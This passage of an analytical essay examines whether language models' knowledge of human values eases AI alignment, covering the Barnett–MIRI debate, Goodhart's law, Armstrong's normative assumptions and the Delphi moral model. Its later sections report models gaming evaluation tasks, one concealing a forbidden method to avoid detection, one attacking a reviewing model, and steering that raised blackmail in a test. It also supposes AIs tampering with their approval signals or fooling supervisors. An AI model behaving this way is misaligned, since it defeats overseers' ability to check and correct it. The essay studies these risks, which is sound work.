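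5. The first task is therefore much easier than MIRI's writers suggested, even though the second remains unsolved.

The second premise is historical, and the texts support both sides. Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron. Soares's first explanation was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. An article on a site where Yudkowsky published his work also suggests that a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value would probably solve the whole problem. But Bensinger's essay and Soares's paper both say that understanding would not be enough. It seems that MIRI's writers thought capturing what people value was hard and making an AI want it was harder, though their best-known stories illustrated the first problem.

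The third premise matters more for the future. Barnett defends it by pointing out that Yudkowsky's essay about wishes refers to "all the judgments you would make", which an ordinary person can already make. Yudkowsky has also said that when he calls alignment difficult, he means that developers can't reliably stop an AI from killing everyone, not that they can't make it morally perfect. Whether average human judgment is a good enough guide to morality is a separate question. On the fourth premise, models do predict many everyday norms well, but less well when people disagree or a case is unusual.

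Soares rejected the third premise in the case of a superintelligence. He thinks careful people can identify what is worth optimising for, but only indirectly, for example by describing a process that would work it out. As a partial test, he suggested training a model on texts from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He expected the next models would not propose anything this indirect on their own. The test would measure originality as well as values, and Soares called it only tangential.

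### Getting a value into preferences

Yudkowsky's main reply to Barnett was that putting something into an AI's preferences is different from putting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always meant preferences. Instilling preferences is already unreliable, and the complexity of values makes it more dangerous. Developers with only rough control over a system's preferences might manage to give it a simple goal but would probably fail to give it a complicated one.

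Another defender of MIRI's position argued that accurate prediction should be easier to train than good preferences. A model with false beliefs about people will make bad predictions, and training will correct it. It will probably reason badly about other subjects too, so general pressure towards accuracy tends to correct its beliefs about people. But a system can be excellent at astrophysics without caring about anyone's welfare, so no similar pressure gives it good preferences.

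A critic pointed out that whether an AI wants what it knows people value depends on what developers train it for. If half of the training examples reward decent behaviour, training penalises indecent behaviour as much as a factual error. Feedback can also become more detailed as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie can then learn that it should lie to protect someone from a murderer.

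The defender answered with the example of an AI that is meant to want as many diamonds as possible. Suppose it actually wants to calculate the digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to get the chance. It will make diamonds throughout training, so rewards for making diamonds can't distinguish it from an AI that wants diamonds for their own sake.

This is a valid objection to inferring a system's goals from its good behaviour in training, but it shows only that the wrong goal is possible, not that it's likely. The pi-calculating AI needs a goal that nobody rewarded, an understanding of its own training and a plan that extends beyond it. A chat model that gives decent advice because training strengthened that habit needs none of these. Another participant asked what evidence we have that GPT-4 merely predicts our preferences and doesn't have them. When its output is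 an action, such as declining to help with a fraud, predicting the approved reply is the same as giving it.

### Phoning a friend

Some of Barnett's supporters argued that GPT-4 had made it easier to build an AI that pursues human values, because developers no longer needed to write out human morality. A few words of code could tell a system to ask GPT-4 what is good. One critic replied that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered. Nobody thinks that would solve the alignment problem, even if a moral philosopher answered.

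Comparing a language model to a stranger on the telephone understates, in some ways, what the model can do. The stranger wouldn't know the circumstances and couldn't follow thousands of decisions an hour. A language model can read the whole record of what a system is doing and assess every step, and it might even share the system's representation of the situation. Norms that a person can apply only occasionally could then affect each decision.

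The critic's point still applies after these improvements, because a system that consults an adviser must also want to follow the advice. Yudkowsky later added that developers can't attach a function to an AI in the abstract, because something physical has to compute it. If a person expresses approval by pressing a button, a clever system may discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to press the button. Similarly, if the adviser is a language model, the system might give it a misleading description or tamper with the computer it runs on.

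Barnett was more optimistic about supervision. He argued that checking a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that developers can use tools without goals of their own to monitor an AI and score its work. His argument is plausible for a proof or a short program, where the checker sees everything that matters, but less convincing for a plan whose effects unfold over years or a system that writes its own account of what it did. His position therefore also depends on the supervisors staying in control and being able to evaluate what they see.

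### When a good score stops meaning a good outcome

A further objection is that GPT-4 learned to give answers that people rate highly, so its verdicts are a proxy for what is good. A proxy can work well in ordinary use but fail when a system searches hard for whatever scores best on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose a model rates nearly every plan sensibly but gives its top rating to one disastrous plan in a million. A system that uses these ratings to choose among 100 plans has about a 0.01% chance of coming across such a plan. A system that considers ten million plans has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one, and it will choose that plan because it has the top rating. The model's ratings are equally accurate in both cases. A test on a few thousand typical situations would probably not reveal the problem.

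One forum user joked that an AI told to do whatever a language model approves of would convert the Earth into copies of a nonsense word known to make GPT models malfunction. More seriously, the AI might find an argument or picture that also fools human raters, leading them to misjudge a disastrous plan.

Barnett answered that the model's judgments only have to be as good as a person's, and that human common sense includes caution. An AI that followed common sense would not immediately do anything drastic and irreversible, and would work out with people what sort of future to build. This would help a great deal if the AI applied that caution to its own search, for instance by stopping at a plan that is good enough. But then safety depends on how the system uses the function. Even a good function is dangerous if the search keeps pushing for a higher score, so developers can't treat the two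 tasks in Barnett's first premise as wholly separate.

### Caring that lasts

Some critics of Barnett accept that current assistants already care about people's preferences, at least in the sense that those preferences affect what the assistants do. One critic said the problem was always to make powerful systems care robustly. Such a system would not also pursue goals that conflict with our preferences, such as a high score. It would apply our preferences correctly in new situations instead of merely seeking approval, and it would keep doing so as part of a much more capable agent. The critic would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that users can't trick into breaking its rules, without separately filtering its inputs and outputs.

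That standard is useful because it doesn't depend on what "really" caring means. It also makes the objection harder to refute, since success today never guarantees success in a stronger system. Barnett could fairly say that he attacked a different claim. He had conceded from the start that motivation was unsolved.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that AIs with strange motives might still be reliable in practice, even in conditions unlike their training. But it calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than us to turn down chances for power if their drives are alien, and recommends moving away from such reliance quickly. It is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about whether relying on such AIs could work, but agrees with them that needing to try would be alarming.

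### A short pointer to a complicated goal

Complexity may matter less than Yudkowsky's reply suggests if a system already has the relevant concept. Specifying the goal then takes only the information that isn't already in the system's model of the world, much as a driver with a map needs only short directions to a house.

Suppose that writing out human values from scratch takes a million bits, but that a trained model already represents about a million concepts, including human welfare, which it learned while learning to predict people. Picking out one of them takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If training has a bias towards simple goals, human welfare is then at much less of a disadvantage compared with, say, the number of paperclips.

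But the saving applies equally to the wrong goals. "What raters approve of" and "what appears to be welfare" are also concepts in the model, and they may take no more bits to pick out than welfare itself. They also fit the training rewards at least as well, because raters can reward only what they notice. If nothing steers the choice, a concept that takes twenty bits to pick out still has only a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, so developers need training that selects the right concept from several similar ones.

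Developers also need a way to connect the concept to what the system does. One sceptic imagined a model in which human values correspond to 4,000 unlabelled nodes out of a trillion, which would be no help if nobody could find them. Barnett replied that developers don't have to find the nodes, because they can ask the model in plain words. Asking works for getting advice, but to make the concept guide the model's own choices, developers rely on training or on changing its internal states. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma that did change its choices, but it worked for whichever character the model was playing, so it gave access to that character's preferences rather than to human values.

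### Why behaviour alone can't reveal a goal

The whole debate assumes that human values can be learned from evidence about people. The obvious evidence is what people do. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough, because people are not perfectly rational. Consider two explanations of how the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played:

- He wants to win, and he usually picks moves that serve his goal.
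- He wants to lose, and he usually picks moves that defeat his goal.

Both predict exactly the same moves. Let R be a goal, and let p be a description of how someone turns a goal into behaviour, so that p(R) is what they do. Now define a second description, q, which turns each goal into the behaviour that p would produce for the opposite goal:

q(R) = p(−R), so q(−R) = p(R).

Someone who consistently pursues a goal and someone who has the opposite goal but always acts against it behave identically in every situation, so further observation can't tell them apart. The second explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the first, so a general preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) can't reliably exclude it. Researchers have to make assumptions about how people's choices relate to their goals, which Armstrong calls normative assumptions.

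In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong recounts an objection from Stuart Russell. Kasparov won a game against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he had been trying to lose and had failed. Armstrong agrees, but he recalls that when he played chess with his young daughter, he did try to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failed because she missed the opportunity. The context makes this explanation absurd for Kasparov and sensible for Armstrong, and people understand the context because they already know about prize money, pride and children.

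Language models have absorbed a lot of knowledge about what people value. Armstrong told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a slightly inferior queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When Armstrong described the same move in a game with a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Armstrong therefore proposes using language models to supply the assumptions a system needs to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

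Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Kasparov has a 20% chance of making the queen move if he is trying to win and a 30% chance if he is trying to lose. If we start out 99.9% sure that he wants to beat Deep Blue, we should still be more than 99.8% sure after seeing the move. If we start out thinking there is a 30% chance that he wants to beat his daughter, we should lower that to 22% after seeing the same move. The two conclusions differ almost entirely because of what we believed before he moved the queen.

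The original result still applies to the proposal, since the assumptions now come from text and from whoever trained the model. One reader got the same sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, but the original version gave various creative and unhelpful replies. This suggests that post-training helped make the assumptions usable. The people who organise the feedback may also influence which assumptions the model applies.

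Armstrong adds two caveats. Because the model works with descriptions, an AI could write well about human flourishing and still mean something different by "human" or "flourishing" when it acts. It would also have to apply these words to situations that nobody has described. An AI whose goal is stated in words has a reason to stretch them, since human flourishing is easier to ensure if more things count as flourishing. A reader objected that this happens only if the AI controls how its goal is interpreted. Armstrong replied that if a separate model does the interpreting, the AI may try to fool it, which is the same difficulty as with the telephone adviser.

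The result also applies to AI systems. An assistant that gives good answers in every test may want to help, or may want high ratings and believe that helping is the way to get them. Developers know more about the assistant than about Kasparov, because they can examine its training and internal states. But they still need assumptions to infer its goals from its behaviour.

### Breaking a rule one can state

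Knowing a norm is not enough to make a model follow it, since models sometimes break norms that they can state. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported in 2025 that some models had gamed its tasks, earning credit without doing the work as intended. When asked, the models acknowledged that the user had not intended this.

This supports both sides of the debate. Barnett claimed that a model can tell us whether an outcome is good, and here the model correctly judged its own conduct. But that knowledge didn't control its behaviour, which fits Yudkowsky and Bensinger's claim that it need not. The result rules out the simpler view that a model which understands its instructions will follow them.

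A model's admission afterwards does not prove that it was aware of the norm while breaking it. The question directs its attention to the user's intentions, just as a driver may realise he was speeding only when a police officer asks. Concealment is better evidence that the model was aware at the time. Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* summarises a report by Anthropic on one of its models. In rare cases, the model got an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again in a permitted way, apparently to avoid detection. Hiding the method makes sense only if the model in some way represented it as forbidden when it used it.

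The same report describes a model that tried to attack another model that had rejected its work. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry about the approval button, though on a small scale. It also shows a weakness in the plan to have one model supervise another, as do the write-ups the essay mentions that mislead AI reviewers about cheating.

Two studies from 2026 also find gaps between what models say and what they do. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not reliably perform better when working toward outcomes they preferred, and Wang and colleagues found that models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. But neither team asked models to state a rule and then tempted the same models to break it, so we can't tell from these results how often models know a norm but don't follow it.

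People also break rules they sincerely accept. A man who cheats on his diet may still care about his health, and that concern probably makes him cheat less often. Similarly, a model that occasionally violates a norm may still be weakly influenced by it. To measure that influence, researchers would have to vary only the norm, for example by permitting a shortcut in half the tasks and forbidding it in the others. If models took the shortcut equally often in both halves, the norm would have no effect on how often they took it.

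### Do values absorbed from text constrain behaviour?

The Cosmos Institute essay defends the optimistic view that such violations are exceptions. It criticizes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The essay accepts the thesis as a statement about all possible minds, but calls it misleading about systems trained on human text, which it predicts will be partly aligned from the start.

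The essay argues that a model can't learn to use words like "promise," "accusation" and "excuse" well without learning the norms behind them, because the meaning of words depends on how people use them. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for an answer, and a person making an excuse accepts a standard but asks for an exception. The essay concludes that a system whose skill consists in following these norms may be unable to ignore them. Post-training would then only have to select from what pre-training supplies, as in the persona selection model.

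This inference has a gap, because being competent with the norms of language includes being able to exploit them. A liar has to know that a promise creates an expectation, or there would be no point in making a false one. The essay considers a similar objection, that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not therefore a saint. It replies that a model trained on the whole range of human moral life has learned the structure that makes post-training work. This explains well why assistants are easy to train, but on this account what they learn from text does not by itself determine which part they play.

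The essay's better evidence is the kinds of mistakes models make. Models bluff, flatter, cut corners and oversell unfinished work, which are familiar human failings, especially among people who are overworked and poorly supervised. None of this looks like the single-minded pursuit of an alien goal. The essay also cites Anthropic's study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which strengthening an internal pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test. The researchers believe such patterns come largely from pre-training. If so, the model has learned from people how they behave when desperate as well as how they think they should behave. The essay accepts that models inherit people's faults along with their virtues.

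It concludes from the resemblance that if models misbehave for human reasons, human remedies may help, such as clearer instructions, better review and rewards for admitting partial failure. That seems reasonable for an assistant that exaggerates how much of a task it has finished. It's less reassuring for a system that can act faster than its reviewers or deceive them, because institutions that restrain people rely on nobody being far more capable than everyone else.

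The essay also argues that if the orthogonality thesis applied strongly to language models, we should have seen more catastrophic misalignment in real use. It was written in 2026, soon after Anthropic described the model in April, so its evidence covers only the period up to then. Bensinger's argument was also about systems much more capable than their makers, and good behaviour by weaker systems is limited evidence about those. The essay acknowledges that catastrophic failures may not have appeared yet.

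The essay names two results that would count against the optimistic view. One is that the framing of a prompt makes no difference to how human-like a base model's behaviour is. The other is that developers can align a system that has never learned from human data as easily as they can align a language model. But Yudkowsky and Bensinger could also expect neither result, because they accept that models learn about people from text. A more useful comparison would hold post-training fixed and vary how much human text the base model had learned from. If the optimists are right, models trained on more human text should break fewer of the rules they can state, even in tasks where cheating would help them succeed and post-training offered no examples to copy.

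## Is what people would say a good guide to what is right?

A model could forecast people's answers perfectly and still act badly if it used those forecasts to decide what to do. People's answers can differ from what they do, from what they would think after reflection, and from what is right. The forecasts would still be useful, since they could replace pollsters' survey panels and let a diplomat check a speech for insults in forty languages before giving it.

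A model that predicts what people would say is also useful only if someone thinks to ask it. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) reports tests of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot from 2023 and 2024. When asked whether a policeman violates an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement, all three recognised the problem. When a scenario put dignity or wellbeing at risk without mentioning either, they nearly always missed the risk. The Kozminski University study described earlier suggests that newer models are better at noticing such risks.

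### Saying and doing

In a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, people agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver if that would save more lives, but they didn't want to own such a car. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) cite this result in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* because they expect a similar conflict over delegating decisions to AI. A carmaker couldn't learn which car it ought to build from a forecast of people's moral answers or from a forecast of sales. Relying on even a perfect forecast of the moral answers would lead it to build a car that few would buy, while relying on the sales forecast would lead it to build one that protects its owner at the expense of pedestrians.

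Francis and colleagues found in 2016 that people chose different solutions when they read about a moral dilemma than when they had to act in a virtual-reality version of it. A model trained on text may therefore correctly predict what someone would choose when reading about a dilemma, but be wrong about what the same person would do when facing it.

What people do is sometimes a better guide to what is right than what they say, and sometimes a worse one. A man who condemns tax fraud and then cheats on his taxes says the right thing but doesn't do it. A landlord who tells a pollster that he would never rent to immigrants may still behave better than his answer by renting to an immigrant family who turns up at his door.

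### First answers and second thoughts

A woman says her family shouldn't tell her father he is dying, because it would take away his hope. Then she learns that he has asked his doctor about it twice, and she remembers how angry she was when a hospital kept her own test results from her. She now thinks they should tell him. Her first answer was sincere, and a perfect forecast of what she would say would have matched it, but a doctor who acted on it would have done something she soon regretted.

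The philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 that ethics could start from many people's judgments about many cases and look for patterns in them. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he later added that people should also revise a principle that clashes with their firmest judgments, and give up a judgment that clashes with a principle they have good reason to keep. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. A prediction of people's first answers provides only the judgments they would start from, before any of this revision.

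In principle, a model could also learn to predict what people would say after reflection. Researchers could give people the facts and the best arguments, then survey them again a month later. But such surveys are expensive, and web text probably contains many more first reactions than records of people changing their minds.

### A model from a slave-holding society

A model trained only on the writing of a society in which most free people accept slavery could say that a master may sell a child away from her mother if the law allows it. If the society's writers gave the same answer in a survey, the model would score very well on every test that compares models' answers with human ones.

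Part of the problem is that the text leaves some people out. Slave-holding societies often kept enslaved people from learning to write, so their views would hardly appear. But including their views might not be enough. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people are free and 40 are enslaved, that 90% of the free approve of slavery, and that all the enslaved object. A model trained on the free people's writing would predict 90% approval, while one trained on everyone's views would predict 54%, which is still a majority. As a present-day example, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) note in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views.

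The text might contain more than the majority's opinion, including a few abolitionist pamphlets, the testimony of people who escaped, and the owners' own speeches about liberty. A capable model could use this material to build a strong case against slavery, as real abolitionists did. But a prediction of what most people would say gives no reason to prefer the pamphlets to the majority's opinion. That preference requires a normative judgment that consistency or the victims' testimony matters more than popularity.

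Learning the right words would not be enough either. Khamassi and his co-authors report the philosopher Kathinka Evers's remark that people are very good at understanding human dignity as belonging to only one ethnic group. Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a system that learns purely from other people's testimony gives ethical answers only if it is lucky with its sources. He thinks an agent should grasp some basic norms without such evidence. That would protect the child in the example if the designers chose the right norms, but designers from the same society might have chosen the right to property.

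Few people believe that the abolitionists were mistaken until they persuaded a majority, or that slavery became wrong on the day they did. Both claims follow from the view that "right" just means "approved by one's society", which leaves no gap between what people would say is right and what is right. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief everyone holds in one age can look absurd to the next, and they see no reason to expect our own beliefs to be an exception.

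### Delphi and its public

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle put Delphi online, a model that would judge any act a visitor described. They presented it in a preprint, *Delphi* (2021). To build it, they took an 11-billion-parameter language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. These came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Software had expanded the collection, for instance by turning judgments into questions or into their opposites.

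Delphi handled context well. It judged killing a bear as "it's wrong", killing a bear to save a child as "it's okay", and killing a bear to please a child as "it's wrong". Jiang and her co-authors report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on cases it had not seen in training. GPT-4, which unlike Delphi had not been trained on the Norm Bank, scored 79.5%. In the human evaluation, an answer counted as correct if at least two of three crowdworkers found it plausible. A score of 100% would therefore have shown that Delphi agreed with crowdworkers, but not whether the crowdworkers were right.

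According to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, the public sent Delphi three million different queries within a few weeks, and its accuracy on these queries fell to a little over 80%. Visitors found that Delphi would approve of genocide if they added "if it makes everybody happy". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the site carried a disclaimer, and soon visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything.

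Many people thought AI2 was building a new moral authority. Yejin Choi, who managed the research, told GeekWire that this was irrational, since teaching a child right from wrong doesn't make the child an authority. But the misunderstanding is easy to explain, because Delphi's site answered "it's wrong" rather than "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong", and AI2 (2021) advertised Delphi in its newsletter as able to suggest moral judgments about any situation.

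The answer about genocide was a bad forecast. Hardly anyone would agree with it, so a more accurate model would not have given it. Prejudice is a harder problem, because an accurate forecast of what prejudiced people would say is also prejudiced. To test for prejudice, Jiang's team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of all the statements and 6.1% of those about people's wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original rejections may therefore have correctly described the world, since poor people and North Koreans often lack these rights in practice.

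### The case against Delphi, and the reply

Talat and colleagues argue that a model that issues moral judgments can't be merely descriptive, because calling an act wrong means telling people not to do it. This is a fair criticism of Delphi's wording, but it doesn't apply to every forecast of what people would say. A reader can accept that "seven in ten Americans would object" and still disagree with the majority.

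Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. In 1907, Francis Galton found that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight was very close to its true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because moral questions have no check like weighing the ox. Their conclusion holds even if moral questions have correct answers. As with pooled estimates of manners, averaging can't remove errors that people share. If a whole crowd has grown up with the same prejudice, asking more of its members won't remove that prejudice from the average.

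Talat and colleagues object on political grounds that nobody can argue with a mixture of crowdworkers' judgments. Moral views change through debate, in which people have to defend what they say. Although each crowdworker could in principle answer for her own judgments, nobody answers for the mixture, which Talat and colleagues describe as "populism without democracy". They add that machines can be safe without any model of morality, as a seat belt is.

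In the 2025 journal version of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues respond to several of these points. They say they released the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgments. They argue that learning from examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules does. They could answer the complaint that much of the data concerns manners or health (one case is drinking soy milk with a soy allergy) by citing research in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. They accept that crowds share prejudices and agree with Rawls that principles must correct those prejudices.

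They tried two such corrections. In one, they collected new judgments on 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and retrained Delphi on these as well. This cut its error rate on the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. In the other, they combined Delphi's answers with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". This raised accuracy by 3.7% on provocative questions from the public but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

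This reply concedes more than it seems to, because researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the crowd to know that the crowd's answers need correcting. Jiang's team took theirs from the Universal Declaration. It is a good standard, but people should be able to ask who chose it and why. The paper concludes that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's daily decisions, and leaves open whether a successor should guide them.

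### Advice that people rate highly

Chatbots now give reasons for their moral verdicts, and people tend to rate those reasons highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without revealing which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

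Style could explain some of this, since chatbots write fluently and acknowledge everyone's feelings. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to reduce its influence in a 2023 pilot study that used twenty of Appiah's columns. The study gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate, then asked people with experience of ethical decisions whether its advice or his was more useful.

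Even if style played no part, a high rating would not make the advice correct. People partly judge advice by whether they already agree with it. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) finds that people's reactions to an AI's verdict depended on whether it matched their own beliefs, as well as on their general attitude to AI. In the slave-holding society, readers would presumably have rated a thoughtful letter on the humane treatment of slaves highly, and a letter telling them to free their slaves poorly.

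Post-training rewards replies that raters prefer, so a post-trained model should get good ratings whether or not its advice is sound. Appiah's advice can't be assumed correct either, and a columnist has to entertain his readers as well as advise them. Researchers could learn more by planting errors in the advice, such as a promise that the adviser overlooks, and seeing whether readers notice. They could also ask people a year later whether they were glad they had followed the advice.

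### Other things to aim at

The usual alternative to the average answer is people's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. This can reduce a complicated commitment to a choice between two options. If a nurse prefers reply A to reply B because A is shorter, developers learn nothing from her choice about what she thinks a good nurse owes a patient.

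One remedy is to show how far people disagree. Allen Institute for AI's *Norms*, a demonstration that came before Delphi, does this with two models. If an ordinary classifier gives "the writer was wrong" a probability of 72%, it could mean that 72% of people would agree, or that the model is 72% sure that everyone would. The institute's models separate the two by giving each possible answer j a positive number αⱼ. With S for the sum of these numbers, the predicted share of people who give answer j, and the standard deviation that expresses the model's uncertainty about that share, are

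pⱼ = αⱼ/S and √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/(S + 1)).

In one of the institute's examples, a model compares volunteering at a school (α = 0.58) with fighting with a sibling (α = 12.40). It predicts that 96% of people would call the fight less ethical, give or take 6 points. In another, the writer never answers friends' texts. The α values for the five possible verdicts add up to only 2.9, and the largest, for blaming the writer alone, is 1.15. The model therefore predicts that 40% of people would blame the writer alone, give or take 25 points, which is too uncertain to rely on.

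A system that takes this approach still has to choose how to act. If 55% of people would tell the dying father and 45% would not, the doctor cannot tell from the percentages what to do. The percentages can also make a prejudice look like one side of a reasonable debate. Hiding the disagreement is no better. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and its advice only approximated what its one trainer would have said.

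Another proposal is to aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky suggested a version for all of humanity in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. This approach would handle the case of the daughter who changes her mind, and it might handle the case of slavery, if slaveholders who fully understood what they were doing would have rejected slavery.

The strongest objection to relying on what people would want if they thought more clearly is that someone must first define clearer thinking. A month with a wise friend and a month with a cult will both change a person's mind, and calling the first reflection and the second manipulation requires a standard chosen in advance. The result may also depend on the beliefs people start with. A slaveholder could make his beliefs more consistent by rejecting universal liberty and keeping his slaves. Nobody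 can survey these idealized people, so a system that claimed to act on their wishes would be very hard to correct.

In a 2024 critique that Ahmed's team builds on, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed replacing preferences with norms for particular roles. An AI would follow standards suited to its job, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, negotiated by the people it affects. Professions already work roughly this way. A good accountant doesn't need to know her client's whole philosophy of life, and she won't falsify the books even if the client wants her to. Role norms are also easier to write down and contest than preferences averaged from a million clicks.

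But roles can be unjust. A plantation overseer had a well-defined job, and he could do it exactly as everyone with a say in it expected. Negotiation helps only if the people who would be harmed can take part, and enslaved people could not. Many jobs for AI are also so new that they have no settled norms.

### Do people expect the same of a machine?

Developers could borrow the norms for human helpers if people expected the same of machines as of each other. Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people do in two experiments on sharing money. In the first, one player decides alone how to split £10 with another. In the second, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. In some versions, a person had delegated the decision to a language model.

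In September and October 2025, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom and 1,505 in the United States rated how socially appropriate each move was on a four-point scale from −1 to 1. They could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings show what people believe others approve of. The table gives the difference in average rating when the split came from a language model instead of a person.

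| Amount for the other player (out of 10) | Making this split | Rejecting this offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| 7 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 |

Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice for people and models alike. But they rated eight of the eleven splits lower when a model made them, and the penalty was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones. They also found it more acceptable to turn down a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was clear only for offers of more than half the money. The other differences in that column, and the +0.07 for giving everything away, could be chance. Participants judged a model that rejected an offer about as they judged a person who did, so they seem to mind a machine dividing the money more than a machine enforcing fairness.

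These differences are small, since one step on the scale is 0.67, but they mean that a model that copied people would not quite meet people's expectations. People disapprove more of a model that keeps £6 of £10 for its user than of a person who keeps as much. Even an equal split is rated 0.20 points lower when a model makes it, so part of the objection is probably to delegating the decision at all, which the model could not remove by behaving better. The sums were small and the games artificial, so the penalty could be quite different for a machine that decides about a job or a hospital bed. A model that learned norms only from text about people could not predict that penalty.

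### The defence of ordinary standards

Ordinary judgment may still be useful. The Allen Institute's *Norms* page argues that nobody needs to solve the trolley problem to stop an AI from bullying people online. Barnett similarly assumed, in his argument about GPT-4, that a system that judged outcomes as well as an average person would avoid the worst ones. Jiang and colleagues cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between the moral systems of different societies. Almost everyone, in almost every period, would have objected to a plan that would kill all of humanity.

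This defence is strongest where people agree most widely. It supports using ordinary norms to rule out certain acts, but gives much less support to using them to decide what the future should look like. The slave-holding society would have objected to the end of humanity, but it also accepted slavery. A powerful system that enforced that society's average opinion might have prevented a catastrophe, but it might also have made abolition impossible by preventing opinions from changing.

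Even a veto needs limits. In that society, helping a slave escape counted as theft, so a system that blocked whatever most people condemned would have returned her to her owner. A safer veto would cover only acts that people in very different societies condemn, including the people those acts would harm, and would leave everything else open to argument.
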